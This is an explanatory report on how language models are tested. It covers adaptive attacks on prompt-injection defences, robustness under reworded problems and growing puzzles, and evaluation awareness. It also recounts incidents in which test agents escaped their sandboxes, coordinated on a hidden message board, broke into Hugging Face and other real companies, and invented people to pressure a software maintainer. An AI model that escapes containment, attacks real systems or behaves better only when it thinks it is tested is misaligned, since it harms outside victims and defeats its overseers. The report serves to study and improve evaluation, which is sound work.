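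Both jailbreak programs revise their prompts after seeing the model's answers, but they predate this defence. They are therefore a weaker test than the attacks Derya and Sunar designed specifically against JBShield. The results for SkillSonar and Self-Evolving Defense also come from the teams that developed those defences. The results give reason to think that a defence can keep part of its value against an attacker who adapts, but an independent team should try to break both defences.

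### How strong an attacker to assume

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. One objection is that real attackers have limits. A scammer may get only one chance to email a stranger's assistant and may never see how it responds. The search program, by contrast, received the result of every attempt and, when it attacked a filter, the filter's confidence score. Assuming unlimited resources also conflicts with norm 4, under which a test should state its attacker or load.

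Security engineers reply that a test should measure the strength of the defence, not the tester's budget. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assume the attacker knows the design. They accept computing power as a limit when an attack would need more than existing technology can supply, as with a good cipher. But Nasr and colleagues do not regard the need for computing power as real security if a cluster of ordinary processors can break the defence in a day.

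In many of these tests, the attackers needed few resources anyway. The search typically needed 14 queries to beat Spotlighting on Gemini, one more than with no defence. Zhang and colleagues limited their attack to ten attempts and still succeeded in most cases. They also found that attackers could practise on one agent and then attack another. Pop-ups tuned against one model had average success rates of between 84 and 95 per cent on two other models with the same defences.

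The objection is stronger when a defence makes attacks noticeably harder. PIGuard raised the median number of queries on Gemini from 13 to 46 and withstood 800 queries in 29 per cent of cases. It is not robust by Nasr and colleagues' standard, because an adaptive attack often beats it. But a company that can detect and block an attacker after 20 queries may find it useful, if it can accept that the agent no longer completes some harmless tasks. Nasr and colleagues themselves say that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated attackers.

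Testers could satisfy both sides by reporting the success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 queries and stating what the attacker knew and could see. A bank could then look at the results for a persistent criminal who has its product's design documents, while a shop could look at the success rate after ten queries.

### What static test sets are still good for

A static test set is a good way to check that repaired faults stay repaired, as norm 7 requires. Anyone can apply the same inputs to each new version with little effort, and a worse result can't be due to a more skilful attacker. The model's answers still vary by chance, so testers should run each attack several times. If an attack worked 30 per cent of the time before a repair and the repair did nothing, a single attempt would still fail 70 per cent of the time, but ten attempts would all fail only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7^10).

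The set should also include harmless inputs. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their malicious pop-ups, and the success rate of the fixed attacks fell from about 90 per cent to zero. But the retrained detector also raised false alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, at a rate of 38.9 per cent for one kind of agent and 76.7 per cent for the other, compared with 1.1 per cent before retraining. If the set had contained only attacks, the retraining would have looked like a complete success.

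A high success rate on a static set of attacks is also informative, because a real attacker can do at least as well by copying the list. A low rate may only mean that the attacks are old or that the developers trained the defence on them. According to Nasr and colleagues, even a strong adaptive test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". When such a test finds a new attack, testers can add it to the static set and run it against every later version.

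## How performance changes when conditions change without an attacker

Even people who aren't trying to break a language model use it under varying conditions. They word the same question differently, mention details that don't matter, and keep a conversation going for hours. Researchers take a task the model can do, change the conditions, and check whether it still succeeds, which is in effect a search for the model's operating envelope.

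An aircraft's flight envelope has physical axes, such as speed and load. If an aircraft flies safely at 300 knots and at 340, engineers have good reason to expect it to fly safely at 320, and envelope expansion depends on that inference. Text has no such axis, because a change to a sentence has no measurable size. Researchers therefore pick something they can count or compare, and most of their studies fall into five kinds.

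| What changes | What the researchers measure |
|---|---|
| The wording or numbers of a problem | Right answers before and after the change |
| The complexity of a puzzle | The number of pieces at which solutions start to fail |
| The length of a conversation | The quality of the result when a user explains the task over several messages |
| The length of a task | The time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time |
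| Test or ordinary use | Differences in behaviour between the two |

### Reworded and renumbered problems

GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. Some of them may have been in a model's training data, so a right answer could come from memory. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, plus rules that keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 versions of a 100-question exam, which they gave to 25 models.

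GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 95.0 per cent on the original problems and averaged 94.9 per cent on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, fell from 87.0 to 79.1 per cent, and its scores on its best and worst exams differed by more than 12 points. Changing the numbers in a problem generally lowered scores more than changing the names.

Some of these drops may be due to chance. A model with a true accuracy of 87 per cent could easily score anywhere from 80 to 94 on a single exam of 100 questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each original score as exact when they tested for statistical significance, and found that nearly all the drops were significant. Critics replied that the original scores are uncertain too. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

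The effects were much larger when the team made the problems longer. For example, they added a second rate change to a question about the price of a phone call, and then a discount for large bills. In a separate set, they added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One clause fewer | Standard length | One more | Two more | Irrelevant clause |
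|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.6 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.4 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 93.6 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The problem includes an irrelevant clause about five of Sunday's kiwis being smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but the model o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

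Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically. The results for o1-preview fit this explanation poorly, since two extra clauses made no difference to its performance. Some of the irrelevant clauses might also mislead a person. In one problem, the task is to work out how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. Both o1 models left the donated items out of the calculation. A pupil who has learned that every number in a school problem is meant to be used might do the same.

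All these models are now old. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change, each at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. This gives a curve for each model, which is closer to norm 3 than a single before-and-after figure. Only GPT-4o mini collapsed when distracting material surrounded the problem, and the stronger models handled most changes of format and wording.

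Results on harder problems are similar. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME, an American contest for strong school mathematicians, in 13 ways and tested eight models on them. The leading models were largely resilient, except that Claude refused many of the altered problems. A refusal is a different kind of failure from a wrong answer, because the user can see that they have no answer. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average, and up to 100 per cent under some of the changes.

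Some changes remain difficult even for models that handle the others well. In *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026), a set of altered school problems in Bangla, the best models scored above 80 per cent on the simpler changes, but scores on a change called "critical thinking" ranged from 6.6 to 31.8 per cent. In GSM-Plus, an earlier English set with the same kinds of change, "critical thinking" means removing a fact needed to solve the problem, and the right response is to point out that it is missing. If the Bangla version works the same way, the low scores mean that models answered problems when they should have pointed out the missing fact, a failure that testing on complete problems would not reveal.

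### Puzzles of increasing complexity

Researchers can use a puzzle's size as something like a load, because they can increase it without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

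In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) used this puzzle and three others to test reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size and checked the moves with a simulator. Most tests compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models that write out their working with versions that don't.

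On small puzzles, models that did not write out their reasoning did as well as or better than models that did, and used fewer tokens. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On larger ones, accuracy fell to almost zero with or without it. The table gives the sizes at which the team reports that reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse on three of the puzzles.

| Puzzle | Size | Moves in the shortest solution |
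|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping (red and blue pieces swap sides) | 4 pieces of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing (actors and their agents share a boat) | 3 pairs | 11 |

The number of moves therefore can't be used to compare difficulty across the three puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. They therefore compare sizes only within each puzzle.

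Two other results surprised the researchers. Near the point of collapse, the models began to write out less of their working, although they had plenty of room for more. They also failed at about the same puzzle size when the prompt gave them a complete method for solving the puzzle and they only had to carry it out.

A model's performance can collapse suddenly even if its reasoning does not break down at some point. Suppose it gets each move right with probability 0.995, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of completing the shortest solution without a mistake is then 0.995 raised to the number of moves.

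| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

Even if the model were equally reliable on every move, success would fall from likely to almost impossible within a few disks. The drop looks steep partly because the axis counts disks rather than moves. But larger puzzles apparently also made individual moves less reliable, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before its first mistake with ten disks and fewer than 50 with 12.

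In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles. They report that accuracy often fell by more than 50 per cent beyond a threshold, and they take an abrupt fall as a sign that a model is matching patterns rather than reasoning. But they also give the formula behind the table above, in which a small, constant error rate is enough to produce an abrupt fall. They define the threshold as the point where accuracy declines most steeply, so a gentle decline would also have one.

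### Calibrating the test rig

Engineers test a load gauge with a known load before trusting it. Otherwise they can't tell a weak wing from a faulty gauge. The argument over *The Illusion of Thinking* was largely about whether its authors had made an equivalent check.

Lawsen (*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025) pointed out that some of the river crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three people, so a model scored zero on those puzzles whatever it answered. Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi tested how much a model could write. Each move takes about ten tokens, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens, and 13 disks would exceed the 64,000-token limit.

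By this calculation, the models should have had ample room for eight disks. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit, but says that models stop long answers early even when they have room to continue. He cites outputs in which a model described the pattern and said it would stop there. He also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all their programs worked. But he ran too few trials for firm statistics, and writing a program is a different task from carrying out thousands of moves without error. His comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, also needed a correction, because an earlier version overestimated how much text the models had to produce.

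Shojaee and colleagues removed the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. Their main finding still held, because the models had already failed at three pairs and at around eight disks. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came at about move 40 of 255, long before a model could run out of space. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 at a temperature of zero to check whether random token choices were causing the mistakes. It failed completely at eight disks, where it had solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with ordinary randomness.

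An independent team, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), then rebuilt both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, which removed the need for long answers, but success still dropped at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used no more than eight disks to avoid the dispute over length. It also found that success collapsed at about seven or eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

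The river-crossing results were very different once the team used only solvable puzzles. Gemini solved crossings with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which can take some 200 moves. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the number of pairs, which the original test had increased as if it were a load, was a poor measure of the puzzle's difficulty.

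A program that checks answers can be wrong even when every puzzle has a solution. In Utsho and colleagues' rules for Checker Jumping, a piece may jump only over a piece of the other colour. Their published checking procedure tests only whether there is a piece in between, so it would accept a jump over a piece of the same colour. Their worked example of another puzzle, measuring four litres with two jugs, stops one step early, with five litres in the larger jug.

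Tests that companies use to compare products have had similar faults. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems in which a model must repair real code, and automatic tests check each repair. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score about 84 per cent on the full set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores. The two faults partly cancel out, but nobody can work out a model's real ability from a score affected by both.

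Testers could find many such faults before testing any model. They could run a solver on every puzzle to confirm that it has a solution. They could also test whether the checking program accepts a variety of correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. For the software problems, they would need several correct repairs written by different people, because the original programmer's repair will usually pass the original tests.

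### Longer conversations

Many users give their instructions over several messages. Someone who wants a program may ask for a list of customers, then say that it should be in alphabetical order, and later add that it should leave out former customers. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated such conversations with 15 models and six types of task. Performance was 39 per cent lower on average than when the models received complete instructions in one message, though a summary chart in the same paper puts the drop at 35 per cent.

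Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' best conversations were only somewhat worse than before, but the gap between their best and worst conversations grew much wider. Laban and Hayashi found that once a model had gone wrong in a conversation, it generally did not recover. Because results vary so much between conversations, a tester who runs each one only once could easily get a result that is misleadingly good or bad.

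Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model can do the task but misinterprets what the user wants. Their method for reducing these misunderstandings greatly reduced the drop in performance across several models, which suggests that much of the ability was still there. The cause matters to a developer deciding what to repair, but the user gets the wrong list of customers either way.

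These experiments change two conditions at once, because the conversation gets longer while the instructions arrive in pieces. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* partly separates the two by also having models solve several complete, unrelated mathematics problems one after another in a single exchange. Open-weight models of various sizes became less accurate on the later problems. Because each problem was fully stated, length alone seems to reduce accuracy somewhat, at least for these models.

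All of this concerns answer quality. A model's refusals might weaken over a long conversation at a different rate, or not at all, so testers would have to measure them separately. Most of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single messages.

### Longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of a task by the time it takes a skilled person. It times people on a collection of mostly software tasks, which take from seconds to many hours. It then has a model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50 per cent chance of success. Of the variables in the five kinds of study, task length is the most like a physical load, because one unit covers many different tasks.

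On METR's original task collection, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its horizon at 80 per cent success was only 27 minutes. Engineers would normally want a success rate much higher than 80 per cent. METR fits a logistic curve, in which multiplying the task length by a given factor always divides the odds of success by the same amount. Extending the curve through the two published points to 99 per cent success gives a task length of about seven seconds. That is too far from most of the data to be a reliable estimate, but it shows that a 50 per cent horizon of nearly five hours implies little about dependable performance.

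The gap between 27 minutes and nearly five hours is also wider than task length alone would produce. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of task, a 50 per cent horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual figure, 27 minutes, is less than a third of that. Some short tasks must be hard for the model and some long ones easy, for reasons other than how long they take a person.

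The numbers also depend on the collection of tasks and the statistical method. In January 2026 METR published results from a revised collection, and the same model's 50 per cent horizon on these tasks was 5 hours 20 minutes. Two months later, a correction to the statistical method lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

Models then began to exceed the range that the task collection could measure. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The figure is therefore a lower bound, like a safe's TL-15 rating. METR needs longer tasks, but a person has to complete each new task to time it, and timing a task of several weeks even once is expensive.

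### In a test and in ordinary use

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its diesel cars, software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned on the full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Laboratory tests had missed it, although the instruments worked correctly, because the cars ran differently during a test.

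Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, could have the same effect without anyone deliberately programming it. Test scenarios often contain clues that real work lacks, such as an invented company or a conveniently placed secret file, and a model can learn during training what tests look like. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which matters a great deal when testers want to know whether an agent would deceive its user. It matters less for a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which has the same solutions in a test as anywhere else.

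In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from the people they worked for. After OpenAI trained its model o3 to consider written rules against such actions before acting, its rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. However, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself made covert actions rarer. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

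Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13 per cent of conversations in one automated set of safety tests. Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic also suppressed the internal activity it associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour then became somewhat more common in some cases. This resembles disconnecting the steering-wheel sensor in the laboratory, except that engineers know what the sensor does, while Anthropic had to infer what the internal activity represented.

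In the Volkswagen case, the remedy was to measure cars on the road. Developers can approximate this before a release by building tests from real conversations, with users' permission, so that the tests contain fewer clues that they are tests. They would still have to check whether the model can tell these tests from real use.

### Failures chosen because they are failures

A collection of failures can make a model look worse than it is, and a test that the model recognises can make it look better. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warned that researchers who wanted to resist hype were making language models sound less capable than they were.

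Bowman also criticised adversarial test sets, for which people write questions until they find ones that a particular model gets wrong. If a model answers 99 per cent of questions correctly, testers can ask it 10,000 questions and keep the 100 or so it gets wrong. The model scores zero on this set, and a second model with similar weaknesses will also do badly. Neither score measures how good the models are. Bowman adds that people often disagree about the right answers to questions about language, so testers could also build a set on which a careful person would score zero.

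Old results cause the same trouble. In 2017, Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to a reading test and reduced the score of one leading system from 81 to 39. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same altered test, but researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also looked at ten papers from a 2021 conference that analysed language models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. He notes that developers try to carry each success over to the next model but have no reason to preserve a failure.

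He thinks underclaiming does practical harm. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Governments that underestimate current models will also prepare too late for stronger ones.

This criticism applies to some studies of changed conditions more than others. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that leading models lose accuracy on altered olympiad problems, but its examples are meant to show that alterations can disrupt a model, and they don't measure how often a typical one would. Mirzadeh and colleagues also wrote their irrelevant clauses to trick models, although they applied them to a fixed set of problems and counted successes as well as failures. The criticism applies less to the puzzle studies, because they report accuracy at every puzzle size,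 including those at which models did well. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from February 2025, so its collapse at eight disks doesn't indicate what the models of late 2026 can do.

A hand-picked failure still matters if an attacker could pick it too. Bowman's objection applies when a writer presents such a failure as typical. He proposes that anyone reporting one state what kind of model failed, whether that model is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was set up to trick it.

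Engineers report the condition under which a failure occurred, such as the A380's wing breaking at 1.45 times limit load. A comparable statement about a language model would be that, at its ordinary randomness setting and with up to 64,000 tokens per answer, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2 per cent of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and almost none with nine. Another team can repeat that test on a newer model, and readers with a very different kind of task can see that the result may not apply to their task.

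## Failures in deployed systems and accidents during tests

Products in use encounter conditions that nobody tried in testing. Engineers record the resulting failures and use them to design better tests. Developers of language models have started to do the same with users' complaints, jailbreaks that circulate online and records of real conversations. In the summer of 2026, they could also learn from accidents in which AI agents taking part in security tests attacked real companies and people.

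### How other fields learn from incidents

In 1954, two de Havilland Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months of each other. De Havilland had tested part of the cabin by repeatedly raising and lowering the air pressure inside it, and that part had survived far more simulated flights than either lost aircraft had made. Investigators repeated the test on a whole Comet fuselage in a water tank, and the cabin burst after about 3,000 flights, real and simulated. The part de Havilland tested had lasted longer because engineers had first used it for a high-pressure strength test, which happened to delay cracking in the metal. Manufacturers now use separate airframes for strength and fatigue tests.

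Health authorities collect reports of problems with medical products in ordinary use because even a large trial can miss a rare side effect. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of VAERS, a US database of health problems after vaccination. Reports to VAERS helped reveal that Covid-19 vaccines sometimes caused myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The authorities issued a warning and changed their dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. A database of faulty medical devices also revealed failures linked to patients' race, which led to new guidance on whom to include in trials.

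Health authorities could calculate a rate from the vaccine reports because they knew how many doses people had received. Among males aged 16 and 17, there were about 106 reported cases of myocarditis per million second doses of the Pfizer vaccine.

Weidinger and colleagues draw three lessons for AI:

- Tests should measure something that predicts performance in real use. By December 2023, fewer than 6 per cent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with the system.
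- Researchers should keep revising what they measure. Car safety campaigns first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, then on how well a car protects the people inside it, and later on pedestrians and cyclists as well.
- Testing needs institutions with money and authority. The US road safety agency, which grew out of a law of 1966, checks cars against compulsory standards, and its work had led to the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres by the early 1980s.

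For example, monitoring might show that users often misunderstand a model's code even though it works. Testers could then start measuring how easy the code is to read.

Most of the historical cases that Weidinger and colleagues chose are successes. The cases are a good reason to collect reports of incidents, but they don't show how to do it for a chatbot, whose wrong answers leave no physical evidence and may go unnoticed by the user.

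### Failures that testing missed

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users posted answers in which the model flattered them and endorsed bad decisions. In one, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbade flattery, but none of the release tests measured it. The company went ahead because the figures looked good. It later traced the fault to a combination of changes in training. One of these changes rewarded answers that users had given a thumbs-up, and people tend to like agreement. The user trial was poorly suited to catching this fault because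 it also measured what people liked.

OpenAI said that it would add tests for flattery, treat faults of this kind as a reason to stop a release, and give more weight to testers' impressions even when measured results were good. It also planned to let volunteers try models before general release. All of this comes from OpenAI's own account. The company did not publish how many conversations the fault affected, so outsiders do not know how often it occurred.

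Attackers also continue to test models after release, and some publish what works. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The people behind 28 accounts had refined theirs for more than 100 days. The five most effective jailbreaks succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days, so OpenAI had had time to find it and test against it.

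Such a collection makes a realistic static test set, but it contains only attacks that people chose to share. Jiang and colleagues looked instead at logs of conversations between users and chatbots and sorted the jailbreak tactics they found into about 5,700 groups.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report faults privately, so that the developer can repair them before anyone exploits them. OpenAI's first programme, in April 2023, paid between $200 and $20,000 for faults in its software but nothing for jailbreaks, saying these were not separate bugs it could simply fix. Anthropic has paid for universal jailbreaks, as in its tests of Constitutional Classifiers. A bounty attracts reports only on what the company agrees to pay for, and only from people who prefer the reward to keeping or publishing their method. Because the reports are private, outsiders cannot count them.

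Developers can also build tests from everyday use. Weidinger and colleagues mention WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks selected from more than a million chatbot conversations, and Clio, a program Anthropic uses to sort conversations by topic without staff having to read each one. In late 2025, OpenAI described a method that starts from past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Its researchers delete the last answer in each conversation and have a new model write a replacement. They found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while giving the user the impression that it had searched the web.

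Few of these records let anyone calculate a failure rate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The site labels the summary of one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), as AI-generated. Readers can count such entries but not the uses that went well. If the number of entries doubles in a year, models may have become more dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have paid more attention.

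Companies also know about failures that outsiders can't see, and they usually choose which ones to disclose. Even a willing company can't just publish its users' conversations, because details about an illness or a family can identify a person after names are removed. Clio protects privacy partly by leaving out topics that only a few people raised, which may exclude rare but serious failures.

### The attack on Hugging Face

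In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and had already told law enforcement about it, without knowing who was responsible. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

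OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, each of which requires an agent to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran without the safety filters, standing instructions and automatic reviews used in the company's public products, because OpenAI wanted to measure the most the models could do. OpenAI also had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but had not applied them to this test. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they got around both restrictions.

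METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what the agents did. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group.

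Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that an agent cannot break into 30 to 40 per cent of the programs through the intended weakness. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The agents had worked out the flags by a shortcut, but they believed the scoring program would check their method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The test was partly at fault, as with the river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. An agent with hacking tools may respond to an impossible task by looking for something else to attack, rather than just giving a wrong answer as a model does with an impossible puzzle.

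OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, as a base for the attack. After Hugging Face shut them out, other agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

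OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run where agents were again exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity took down an internal service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the break-in began on 11 July. The managers who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

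OpenAI locked away the research model and made its test environments more isolated. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after tuning some of its monitors on the incident.

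The company also used the accident to create a new test, which measures how readily a model tries to compromise the systems around it during ExploitGym. This tendency could be more than 100 times lower with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions.

### Breaches in a contractor's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional company's network and find hidden text. Anthropic's usual filters and monitoring against misuse were off. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a contractor. The models were told that they had no internet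 access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

Three models were involved:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into its systems. The model had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation.
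- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents. The earliest dated from April, so they had gone undetected for about three months. BTW Media points out that three incidents in 141,006 runs do not amount to a failure rate of 1 in 47,000, because the runs differed in model, test and settings.

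Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the models' tendency to act as their developers intend. It argues that the models mostly believed they were in a simulation, as they had been told. This does little to explain why Opus 4.7 kept going after it had recognised a real company.

A larger search in September raised the total to four incidents, all in tests from the same contractor, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

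Other developers had similar incidents, including Meta, whose model hacked a real company during a safety test. The Next Web had earlier described the cases as "three breaches, three labs, one vendor". It attributed them to a problem with how tests are supplied rather than to separate model failures. A mistake in a shared test environment can affect every developer that uses it, so each developer needs to check the environment before connecting a model to it.

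### The UK institute's tests

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks and had seven models make a total of 122 attempts to find protected information in them. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the attempts, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

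Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on people's vigilance.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3 per cent). These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

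AISI ended the runs within an hour of discovering the problem, three days after the behaviour had begun. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. Agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists five possible factors. One is that nobody had told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI now requires a specific reason for granting internet access. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a test, and more checks that each task has a solution.

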